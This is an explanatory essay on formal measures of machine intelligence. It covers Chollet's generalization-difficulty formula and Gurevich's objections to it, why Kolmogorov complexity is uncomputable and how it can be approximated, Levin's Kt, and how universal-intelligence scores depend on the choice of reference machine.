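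Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that learning speed is not constant. One student may learn quickly but slow down after mastering 90% of the material, while another starts slowly and is faster from that point on. Chollet's threshold allows a comparison at any given level of skill, but the student who reaches 50% more efficiently may not be the one who reaches 95% more efficiently, and someone has to choose the level. Chen also cites evidence that children learn better than adults, which would imply that intelligence declines with age if it is defined as learning efficiency. Chollet's formula, if anything, strengthens this implication, because it counts an adult's extra knowledge in P whenever that knowledge is relevant to the task.

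### The shortest program that fits the past

Chollet argues that the simplest rule that fits the training situations often doesn't work in new ones, because the shortest program for past situations leaves out everything they did not require, and some of that may be useful later. If the simplest rule always worked, generalization difficulty (GD) would be close to zero for every task.

Chollet's example uses labeled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labeled False and 0.15 is labeled True. One of the shortest programs that gets both right is "x > 0", but it gets a third point wrong, −0.1, which is labeled True. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one would get the third right, since −0.1 is 0.25 from the True point and 0.65 from the False one.

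The example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because two points don't determine where the boundary lies. With those two points stored, the nearest-neighbour program answers True for everything above −0.3, the midpoint between them. The rule "x > −0.3" would give the same answers, and it is barely longer than "x > 0". If the third label had been False, "x > 0" would have been right and the nearest-neighbour program wrong. Storing the points does make it possible to revise the answer, because a third point can shift the boundary, whereas "x > 0" contains no trace of the data behind it.

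In *François Chollet: Measures of Intelligence*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet gave two more examples. The shortest program that would have made the best choices for a child during the first ten years of life would be useless for the next seventy, which is why children explore and remember things that have no obvious use. Similarly, the shortest description of the best investment strategy over the past twenty years might be to buy Apple and later Tesla, but a careful investor holds a mixture of stocks because the next twenty years may be different. Chollet said he had once believed that cognition is compression and now saw compression as one of cognition's tools.

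This looks like a direct rejection of Occam's razor, but the well-known theorem that supports the razor may not apply to the situations Chollet is concerned with. *“Occam”-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a page of notes on learning theory, summarises the theorem as saying that a simple rule that classifies a sample well will very probably keep working on cases outside the sample. Such theorems need enough data, and they assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which may not be true in the evaluations Chollet has in mind. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) suggests a reason why the shortest program might not be the best. With only three examples to fit, a program that has part of the output written directly into its code may be shorter than one that contains the real rule.

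Chollet's objection applies less to Solomonoff's method than to a policy of always choosing the shortest program, because Solomonoff's method keeps every program that fits. If "x > −0.3" takes ten more bits to write than "x > 0", it starts with about a thousandth of the weight, but it takes over as soon as the third point rules out "x > 0". Solomonoff's programs also have to reproduce the observations themselves, while TrainSol only has to reproduce the best responses to past situations. A program that reproduced everything a ten-year-old had seen and heard could not leave out the parts that seemed useless. The example of the child is therefore a much weaker objection to compressing experience than to compressing behaviour.

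Chollet's more recent work seems closer to Occam's razor. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a 2026 interview on the podcast Lightcone, his lab, Ndea, is trying to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. It follows the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest model is most likely to generalise. This need not contradict the 2019 paper if the aim is to model the data and not just reproduce the right answers, but the emphasis has moved.

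The series 2, 4, 6, 8 shows most clearly how Chollet's measure differs from universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter chose their weights to reward the kind of reasoning that continues the series with 10. In Chollet's scheme, the shortest rule that fits the four numbers also gives the fifth, so the task has almost no generalization difficulty and solving it adds almost nothing to a system's score. Chollet writes that a system producing only the simplest program consistent with the known data could do well only on tasks of this kind.

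*On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) nevertheless describes his formula as basically a generalisation of Υ that takes prior knowledge into account. Both formulas add up performance over many tasks, but Υ uses complexity to weight each environment. Chollet lets the evaluator set the weights, through ω, and uses complexity to measure the distance between what a system was given and what it had to achieve.

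### Gurevich's objection

The logician Yuri Gurevich admires Chollet's paper but thinks its mathematics does not work. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces entirely to it. He notes that Chollet uses the language of algorithmic information theory without proving any theorems about his ideas. His main complaint is that Chollet relies on the invariance theorem, which gives a much weaker guarantee for a ratio of two complexities than for Kolmogorov complexity itself.

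Suppose that in one language the numerator of GD is 1 bit and the denominator 100 bits, so GD is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another language, every complexity is a million bits greater. The numerator is then 1,000,001 bits and the denominator 1,000,100, so the same task has a GD of about 0.9999.

Such a language can be made from any ordinary one by adding the rule that every program must begin with a particular block of a million bits, which the machine checks and then ignores. The new language can still express every program, but every K and every conditional K rises by exactly a million. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because a million is a constant.

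The padding distorts the full measure more than Gurevich's example suggests. P and E are differences between complexities, so the extra million cancels out in their numerators but remains in their denominators. Both shrink almost to zero, while GD rises towards 1. In the comparison above, A's score would go from 0.8 to about 2,001 and B's from 0.25 to about 1,250. A still leads, but other pairs of systems change places. A system with 600 bits unexplained and 500 bits of priors and experience scores 1.2, while one with 200 bits unexplained and 250 bits of priors and experience scores 0.8. In the padded language, the first scores about 2,001 and the second about 4,001.

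Nobody would choose that language. Gurevich has his student point out that one can work with a fixed universal language, carefully chosen to contain little built-in information. Chollet does assume a fixed machine, though he doesn't specify which one. With a sensible choice, the effect on GD depends on the size of the constant relative to the length of the solution. For a 1,000-bit solution with 400 bits unexplained, adding 10 bits to both figures would move GD only from 0.40 to 0.41, while adding 1,000 bits would move it to 0.70. For a solution of a million bits, even an extra 1,000 bits would barely change GD.

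Earlier in the conversation, Gurevich had shown that no finite constant bounds the difference in K between all pairs of languages. If one tosses a coin N times and adds to the language a short command that prints the result, a string that needed about N bits now needs only a few, and N can be as large as one likes. A developer could add a command that prints the solution to a particular task in the same way, so the language has to be chosen before the tasks, and the developer must have no control over it. Gurevich accepts the student's reply as "true, at least in principle", but he adds that no program can compute K, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. Fixing the language therefore makes GD well defined but doesn't supply its value.

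Gurevich concludes that algorithmic information theory isn't important to Chollet's approach, which isn't really founded on it. He says the theory typically serves as motivation and inspiration in the literature, and can do the same here. I think he is right about how people can use the formulas but a little harsh about what they achieve. For instance, they show that prior knowledge should be measured in the same unit as training data, which the phrase "skill-acquisition efficiency" doesn't make obvious. Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the paper. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model but wanted to know which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

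Chollet expected researchers to use a "computable approximation" of his formula, but he didn't provide one or quantify generalization difficulty for his own ARC puzzles. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses his ideas in much the way Gurevich recommends. It builds tasks by combining rules, and sets their difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, it withholds from training. Most of its levels require what Chollet calls local generalization, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind. The hardest level is a small step towards broad generalization, which means handling unfamiliar kinds of cases. Counting withheld rules gives a difficulty that anyone can check, but it only works for tasks built from known rules.

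## Why can Kolmogorov complexity not be computed, and how closely can it be approached?

Gurevich's remaining objection to Chollet's formula is that no program can compute K. The proof is short, and it also applies to the weights in universal intelligence.

### A short program for a complicated string

The argument is a formal version of the Berry paradox, which *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) states as "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words". This phrase has twelve words, yet it seems to define the number. The paradox depends on the vagueness of "define" in English, and giving the word the exact meaning "print with a program" turns the paradox into a proof that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed.

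Suppose someone had a 900-bit program that computed K for every string. A second program could contain it, use it to compute K for each string in order, starting with the shortest, and print the first string whose K exceeds 1,000,000. The search must end, because programs of up to a million bits can print only finitely many strings. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits to write, and the search instructions take perhaps 80 more, so the second program has about 1,000 bits. But it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the 900-bit program can't exist.

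A longer program for K has the same problem. If the program for K had 50 million bits, the search program could look for a string with K above 100 million. Raising the target from a million to 100 million adds only about 7 bits to the search program, so some target always exceeds the search program's length.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves that no program can give the right value of K on an infinite set of strings and run forever on all the others. This does not rule out finding K for individual strings, and people can work it out for some very short ones.

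### The programs that never stop

The obvious way to find K(x) is to run every program up to about the length of x and note the shortest one that prints x. But some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell which ones (the halting problem). Suppose a 500-bit program has printed x, while a 300-bit program has been running for a year. If the 300-bit program prints x tomorrow, K(x) is at most 300. It could be searching for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and print x only if it finds one. Someone would then have to prove the conjecture to show that the program will never print x.

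If we could tell whether any given program halts, we could in principle compute K by discarding the programs that never stop and running the rest. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) therefore treats the uncomputability of K as a version of the halting problem.

The converse also holds, so the two problems are equally hard. Suppose K were known for all strings of m bits. One could then run all programs in parallel until, after some number of steps T, every string had appeared from a program whose length equals the string's K. If a program stops only after T steps, repeating the search for as long as that program runs would find the K of every m-bit string, and a few more instructions would print one that has no program shorter than m bits. The program and these added instructions together print that string, so the program itself can't be much shorter than m bits. Any program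 much shorter than m bits that is still running after T steps will therefore never stop.

Knowing a string can help surprisingly little in finding its Kolmogorov complexity. For a million-bit string x, the complexity K(x) is a number that takes about 20 bits to write. Vitányi reports a proof that, at every length, there are strings for which knowing x saves only a constant number of the bits needed to write K(x). For these strings, most of the information in K(x) is about which programs halt.

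### Approaching K from above

Trying every program gives upper bounds on K(x) that improve over time. The procedure runs all the candidate programs for one step each, then two steps, then three, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases, and because it is a whole number, it reaches K(x) after finitely many steps and stays there. Mathematicians call a quantity that can be approximated this way upper semicomputable.

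No test can confirm in general that the record has reached K(x), because one could then compute K by running the search until the test succeeded. A time limit calculated in advance from the string doesn't work either. The longest running time among halting machines of a given size, known as the Busy Beaver function, grows faster than any computable function, so some short programs outlast any such limit.

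Vitányi also describes an algorithm that, given x, quickly produces a list of candidate programs guaranteed to include one at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for x. The algorithm can't identify which one it is, because shorter candidates may never halt, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will halt.

Few strings can be shortened by more than a handful of bits, so a program that estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of every n-bit string as n would almost always be nearly right. But it would be badly wrong about strings with a hidden pattern, such as the digits of π, and the definitions of intelligence are concerned with patterns.

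Practical estimates rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Vitányi accepts the size of a compressed file as an estimate for natural data, assuming that such data contain no hidden mathematical patterns like the digits of π. He is more critical of the method Hector Zenil and colleagues developed for very short strings. They run many small Turing machines and assign lower complexity to strings that come out more often, so a string that appears once in 1,024 outputs gets a complexity of 10 bits. Levin's coding theorem justifies this conversion only up to an additive constant, which Vitányi puts well above 100 bits, while the complexities in the experiments are probably below 20.

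### Why lower bounds stop

A program can also give lower bounds on K, trivially by always answering 0. Shen proves that the answers of any such program never exceed some fixed number. If they could be arbitrarily large, a short program could search for the first string with a lower bound above 1,000,000 and print it, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

Gurevich uses this ceiling to show that no computable estimate always stays within a fixed distance of K. If a computable estimate f(x) were always within 1,000 bits of K(x), then f(x) − 1,000 would be a computable lower bound on K(x), so it would have a ceiling. K would then have a ceiling too, since it is never more than 2,000 bits above that lower bound. But K has no ceiling, because there are only finitely many programs of each length. Similarly, no computable estimate always stays within a factor of two of K, since half of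 that estimate would be a computable lower bound without a ceiling.

Chaitin proved that mathematical proof has the same limit. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a program can list its theorems one by one. If all of them are true, there is a number c such that the system never proves a statement "K(x) > n" with n above c. Otherwise, for some large n, a program shorter than n could search the theorems for one of the form "K(x) > n" and print x, which would make that theorem false.

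Shen estimates that c is at most about 100,000 for the most natural choices of axioms and reference machine. A string produced by a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, since a simple count proves that nearly all million-bit strings do. But neither formal arithmetic nor standard set theory can prove this of any particular string. The limit applies to everything that follows from the axioms, so greater ingenuity in finding proofs doesn't help.

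### What this means for the two definitions

Universal intelligence weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An upper bound on K therefore gives a lower bound on the weight. If the upper bound is 10 bits too high, the weight is about 1,000 times too small, and no algorithm can bound such errors in general.

The environments are also programs, so the halting problem comes up again. A tester waiting for an environment's next output can't always tell whether the program is slow or will never produce one. Legg and Hutter allow only environments that always produce a next output and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and no algorithm can separate these from the rest.

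The sum also has infinitely many terms. For any margin of error, some finite list of environments is enough, but calculating the margin for a particular list requires the total weight of the environments it omits, which again depends on K.

A single run in which a program prints x establishes an upper bound on K(x). In Chollet's formula, however, a candidate for Sol, the shortest solution to a task, has to reach the threshold on average over all possible evaluation runs. If there are infinitely many runs, or if the candidate might hang in one of them, a finite trial may not settle whether it qualifies, and the tester may then lack even an upper bound on K(Sol).

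Good upper bounds would still leave generalization difficulty (GD) uncertain in both directions. If the shortest known solution has 1,000 bits, and the shortest known way to derive it from the training solution and the system's initial state has 400 bits, GD appears to be 0.4. Finding a 100-bit derivation would lower this estimate to 0.1, while finding a 500-bit solution that still takes 400 bits to derive would raise it to 0.8. Chollet's measures of priors and experience have a similar problem because they are differences between complexities, and upper bounds on two quantities do not bound their difference.

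### How uncomputable are Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Solomonoff's predictor cannot be computed, because it makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. Suppose a program computed his universal prior, M, exactly. Another program could then work out at each step which bit M makes more likely and write the other one, so the predictor would be wrong every time. But if the program that generates this sequence has length K, Solomonoff's method makes at most K mistakes on it, which is a contradiction. The same construction produces, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step.

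In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) require any ideal to be at least limit computable, meaning that some program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right answer, even if nobody knows when the estimates are close. K and M both meet this requirement. For M, one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) each time a program finishes printing x, and the total climbs towards M(x).

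A prediction is the ratio of two such totals. Both totals rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. The estimates of the ratio still converge, so prediction is limit computable, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

A variant of M excludes programs that eventually stop printing symbols. It is harder to approximate than M because this requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter prove that for some reference machines, no program produces estimates that converge to it.

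AIXI is not limit computable either. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give two reasons. First, no procedure can always recognise when two actions have exactly the same expected reward, even though either action would do. Second, the usual formula for an unlimited future counts only futures in which the environment never stops responding. An agent is limit computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and calculates expected reward recursively, one step at a time. Leike and Hutter also constructed a limit-computable variant of BayesExp, the exploring agent, that keeps its long-run guarantee.

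Limit computability is of little practical help. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) observes that nobody can build an AI system that uses Solomonoff prediction. Solomonoff himself suggested in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for methods that people can run. It can do so only in part, because a shorter program for some data shows that a method missed a pattern, but for long data no formal system can prove that a method found the shortest description.

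### Levin's Kt and universal search

A time limit removes the halting problem, but it changes the quantity. Leonid Levin's version adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(running time of p) : U(p) = x }

Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its Kt, so even a trillion steps add only about 40 bits. A program for the digits of π therefore still has a low Kt. The short program that plays perfect Go by exhaustive search would gain 500 bits if it needed 2^500 steps.

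Kt is computable. For a 1,000-bit string, a program that quotes the string might give an upper bound of 1,050 on its Kt. To do better, a program of l bits has to finish in fewer than 2^(1,050 − l) steps. The search therefore always ends, because it has to run only finitely many programs, each for a limited number of steps.

Universal search, also Levin's idea, finds programs in order of Kt. It works in rounds. In round k, every program of l bits gets 2^(k − l) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share. Round k takes at most 2^k steps in total, because each program's code shows where it ends. A 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps has a Kt of about 50, so it finishes in round 50, after about 2^50 steps in total. The times below assume a computer that runs a billion steps per second.

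| Program length | Running time | Kt | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,000 steps | about 30 | about a second |
| 40 bits | 1,000 steps | about 50 | about 13 days |
| 40 bits | 1,000,000 steps | about 60 | about 37 years |
| 60 bits | 1,000 steps | about 70 | about 37,000 years |

Universal search can solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, describes it as the best general method for such problems, despite the factor of 2^length. Any other method is itself a program on the list, so universal search is slower than that method by at most a constant factor, but if the program is 500 bits long, the factor can be as large as 2^500.

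K has a property called symmetry of information, a theorem that Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*. The complexity of two strings together is K(x) + K(y|x), up to a small error, so x contains as much information about y as y does about x. Ronneburger proved in 2004 that this fails for Kt.

Running time can break the symmetry, as prime numbers show. A short program can quickly compute the product of two large primes. Another short program can recover the primes from the product by trial division, so the primes have a tiny K given the product. But for primes of several hundred digits, trial division would take longer than the age of the universe. If the solution to a task consisted of the two primes, Chollet's formula would treat a system that starts with their product as already having nearly all of the solution. Using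 Kt in the formula would count the work of finding the primes.

### Computable but not feasible

Exhaustive search for Kt takes time that grows exponentially with the string's length, but nobody has proved that computing Kt must take that long. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes it as a longstanding open problem to show that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length) can decide whether a string's Kt is below a given limit.

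Researchers know more about a simpler variant with a fixed time limit. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a polynomial such as n². Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that computing K^t is mildly hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. "Mildly hard" means that every fast algorithm, even one that uses random choices, gets K^t wrong for some minimum share of strings. If that share were 1/n², for instance, the algorithm would fail on at least one in a million strings of 1,000 bits. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and secure private-key encryption and digital signatures exist only if they do.

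Pseudorandom generators help explain the connection. A generator stretches a short secret, perhaps 128 bits, into a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has a low K^t, because the secret and the generator together make a short, fast program for it. A million real coin tosses have a K^t of about a million. A fast algorithm that computed K^t for every string could therefore tell the two apart, so the generator would not be secure.

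Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody had proved it when Liu and Pass wrote. Later work has linked one-way functions to the hardness of other variants of Kolmogorov complexity, and *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists several of these variants. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the Liu–Pass theorem as a limit on what efficient procedures can learn about a string's shortest description from the string alone.

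A time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity can be computed, but no fast algorithm can do so reliably if ordinary encryption is secure. The hard part is finding the shortest description of a given string. A test designer can instead begin with a program and run it to get the string, which gives an upper bound on the string's complexity. Some tests use Kt in this way.

### Can growth rates replace exact values?

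Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to get around uncomputability by asking only how fast a quantity grows. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

Here C(S) is the system's length in bits, including its stored data, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not shorten the description of the other, so the definition of N uses K. A system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger while C stays fixed.

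Choi's main example is multiplication. The rules and a 10-by-10 table take about 800 bits. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so log₂ N is about 6.6n. Dividing by 800 bits gives a density of about 0.08 for 10-digit numbers and about 8 for 1,000-digit numbers. A system that stored every answer separately would need more space for each new pair, so its density would fall towards zero as the number of pairs grew.

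Choi argues that output complexity provably grows with input length whenever a system repeatedly applies a short, fixed rule. Most n-bit inputs are incompressible, and Choi reasons that a rule of fixed size can't compress them, so their outputs must also have complexities proportional to n. Outputs for unrelated inputs share only the rule, so one output reveals little about another. The argument doesn't require computing K for any particular string.

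The first step is sound. A counting argument shows that most strings are complex without identifying any particular complex string, so it doesn't conflict with Chaitin's theorem. Similarly, Suzuki and Wang proved their inequality about explanations of AI without computing any of the complexities in it.

The step from inputs to outputs is mistaken. A short rule can't shrink most inputs in a way that allows their recovery, but it can throw information away. Take a program that reads an n-bit number one bit at a time and reports whether it contains an odd number of 1s. It is short and repeats a single rule, but it has only two possible outputs however large n is, so its density never grows. Shen gives the correct general result that a fixed program can't raise the complexity of its input by more than a constant, though it can lower it. Choi's conclusion holds for multiplication, because a product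 leaves few possibilities for its factors. The general claim needs another condition, such as requiring that most of the input be recoverable from the output.

Even with this condition, the criterion is easy to meet. A program that repeats its input unchanged is tiny and has 2^n possible outputs, nearly all pairs of which are independent. Its density therefore grows without limit, so it meets Choi's criterion for knowing its domain. Choi accepts that a truly random source also technically meets the criterion, and treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the domain.

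No one can observe unlimited growth in a real system. Choi proposes giving the system a problem too large for it to have stored the answer, then checking whether its steps follow a regular rule. This is a reasonable test of generalization, but it relies on an examiner recognising the rule and doesn't involve K.

Growth rates also don't provide the numbers that the other two definitions need. Universal intelligence requires the weight of each environment, and a ten-bit error in complexity changes a weight about a thousandfold. Chollet's GD requires the ratio between two complexities for a particular task, and if both grow in proportion to n, the ratio could still be 0.1 or 0.9.

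## How much does the score depend on the choice of reference machine?

Even if the exact value of K were known for every environment, universal intelligence would have no definite value, because an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter did not specify one. The invariance theorem limits the effect of switching machines to a constant, but Gurevich used a coin-toss command to show that this constant can be arbitrarily large.

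Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* uses the same idea to build a machine called U_bad. Given the one-bit program 0, U_bad prints a particular string s of a million random bits. If a program starts with 1, U_bad skips that bit and runs the rest as an ordinary machine, U_nice, would. U_bad is therefore universal, though contrived. The shortest program for any other string is at most one bit longer on U_bad than on U_nice, but the probability of s under the universal prior rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice to more than one half on U_bad.

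The choice of reference machine does little harm in most of algorithmic information theory. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the theorems proved in the field always hold for every universal machine, and a fixed constant matters less as strings get longer. Neither point applies to Υ. Whether one agent outscores another can depend on the machine, and *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with complexities of 100 bits or less determine almost all of the score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary program text, too few for an interpreter of any familiar language, so the constant can easily exceed the complexities that matter.

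### Changing the order of two agents

Changing an environment's complexity by c bits multiplies or divides its weight by 2^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds the same exponential effect in models trained to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. The average-case guarantee for these models has the same form on a new machine, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the program that translates between the two machines.

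Agents A and B from the earlier example show that a small change in the reference machine can reverse a ranking. A earned rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in the three environments, and B earned 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9.

| Machine | Complexities of the three environments | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 5 and 10 bits | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| V | 4, 4 and 10 bits | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| W | 5, 3 and 10 bits | 0.053 | 0.129 |

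Switching the reference machine from U to V changes each complexity by at most one bit, but B overtakes A. On W, B's score is more than twice A's.

The invariance theorem guarantees that a ranking survives a change of reference machine only when one score is much larger than the other. If complexities change by at most c bits, each agent's score changes by at most a factor of 2^c, so the ranking is certain to survive only if one score is more than 4^c times the other. For c = 1 the ratio must exceed 4, and A's lead on U is only about 1.3 to 1. The ratio may also have an upper limit. If an environment that gives every agent the full reward has a complexity of 15 bits, every agent scores at least 2^(−15), so no ratio can exceed 2^15 and the theorem guarantees no ranking once c reaches 8.

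### Machines that favour a chosen agent

Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the choice of reference machine can make a single environment decide nearly the whole score. His machine produces a chosen environment from the one-bit program 1. It runs forever on any program that starts with one to twenty zeros followed by a 1. If a program starts with 21 zeros, it runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The chosen environment has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than a millionth. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue gets close to the highest possible score, although Legg and Hutter expected it to score very low.

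Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, so if agent A beats agent B in some environment, B beats A in another. Hibbard's construction can produce a reference machine that gives either environment enough weight to determine which agent scores higher. Therefore, unless two agents tie in every environment, each scores higher than the other under some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own machine, can score close to 0 on another. They scale rewards so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. For any ε above 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI scores at most ε while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.

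The proof builds a trap environment around AIXI's first action. Say that action is "left". In the trap, an agent that starts with "left" gets a reward of 0 forever, and any other agent gets 1 forever. The new prior puts a weight of 1 − ε on the trap and spreads ε over all environments in their old proportions. It is still universal because every environment has some weight. With ε = 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with "right" and never learns anything scores at least 0.999. The trap is a simple program, so unlike U_bad, this machine doesn't need to contain a long random string.

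The same method can make AIXI itself behave badly. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like the old mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. Their new mixture, which they call a dogmatic prior, gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the old mixture a weight of ε/2. Both parts predict the same observations while the agent follows the policy, so experience never changes their relative weights. Departing from the policy has an expected value below ε, so AIXI keeps doing nothing as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so.

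An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original machine. If the dogmatic prior supplies the test's weights instead, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also describe a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, worse than random guessing.

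A bad choice of reference machine does less harm to Solomonoff's predictor than to AIXI, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. The choice can cause extra mistakes, but only a limited number. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if AIXI wrongly expects an action to be disastrous, it may never find out that the action is harmless.

Leike and Hutter also built a reference machine on which all agents with a lifetime of m rounds get the same score. Its programs all begin with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, and averaged over all the ways of scrambling them, the actions make no difference. In an extended version of his paper, Hibbard (2008) had proved a similar "no free lunch" result for finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all such environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent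 earns the average reward. A useful score therefore needs unequal weights, which someone has to choose.

### Restricting the choice to simple machines

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents could depend on the reference machine. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, measured, for instance, by the number of states and symbols in its rules. They expected that switching between simple machines would then matter little for highly intelligent agents.

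Such a limit would exclude U_bad, whose rules must contain a million random bits. It might not exclude a machine that favours the trap, because the trap takes few rules to describe. Leike and Hutter consider a related requirement, that short translators exist in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. For a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the translator that runs the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic one needs only 7 bits. The other translator must describe the standard machine, the policy and ε, which takes few bits if the policy is to do nothing. The limit would have to be tight to exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter also object that the requirement only moves the choice to the standard machine.

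Müller tried to identify natural machines without first choosing one as the standard. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, while the reverse takes about a million. He therefore imagined a random walk in which each machine receives random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. The walk should rarely visit contrived machines, so the share of time it spends at each machine could serve as that machine's weight.

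No such long-run shares exist over the set of all machines. Müller constructed an endless series of machines in which each one almost certainly imitates the next, so the walk can follow the series and never come back. He also argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because relabeling the output strings always gives machines that are equally natural. Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the problem either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that mixing all universal machines gives the same class of priors as choosing one of them.

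Researchers could agree on a reference machine instead of proving that one is best. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Anyone who prefers another language would supply an interpreter for it, which would count as part of their background knowledge. Meulemans and colleagues assume a fixed machine of this kind. A convention would stop people from designing a machine around a favoured agent, provided they adopted it before seeing the agents. But it would not show that the resulting ranking is better than one from another minimal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* warns that, for the computable approximations people can use in practice, the difference between a natural and a contrived machine may never disappear, however much data arrives.

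### Choosing a machine that resembles the world

Some designers would use the machine's bias deliberately. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) compares several kinds of machine. A machine like the programming language Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly in terms of lists. A machine like Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. In each case, a developer could raise an agent's score fastest by working on the favoured kind of environment. A very simple machine would favour small mathematical and logical problems, like those in some IQ tests.

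Legg and Veness think that a complex reference machine should closely resemble the structure of the real world, since otherwise the most likely environments might be bizarre. The test would then be a simulated reality in which each challenge is as common as it is in life. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They chose a very simple machine for their first test because complex ones are much harder to develop.

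Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. Numbers describe much of the physical world, and they let an agent notice that a new situation is close to an old one, which is difficult with unstructured symbols. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) uses the universe itself as the reference machine, so the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it.

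A realistic reference machine would partly answer Dominitz and Manski, who saw no reason to believe that simple environments are more likely. The weights would come from evidence about the world, so a high score would suggest success in it. But designers would first need to know how often different challenges occur, which is the difficult part of the problem. The weights would then depend mostly on their model of the world rather than on Kolmogorov complexity. Using the universe itself as the reference machine would avoid the need for a model, but nobody knows how to find the smallest machine for a given message.

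### Letting agents practise

Legg and Veness say that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score well on any machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. Training would help against the trap, because an agent that started with "left" in one run and received nothing could start with "right" in the next, if it recognised the situation.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never try anything but the policy that prior favours, so it would learn nothing from practice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that such agents learn enough to act well if another policy explores enough for them. A trainer could therefore force the agent to explore. The agent can't tell when it has explored enough, because that depends on which environment it is in.

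The score depends on the reference machine even for a well-trained agent, because training makes the favoured environments more familiar but leaves their weights unchanged. On Hibbard's chess machine, about half the samples would be chess, so the agent that learned chess best would score highest. Legg and Veness concede that the machine matters for more limited agents. With typical learning algorithms and a fairly natural machine, they expect its influence to be important, but perhaps not enough to prevent a useful test.

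### Whose knowledge should the machine contain?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, and he considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary part of his theory.

His view suits a learner better than a test, because a learner's prior can reasonably express what that learner already knows, while a score is supposed to compare learners who know different things. Reporting the machine along with the score would make the score clear, much as stating the unit does for a length. But unlike a change of units, a change of machine can reverse the ranking of two learners.

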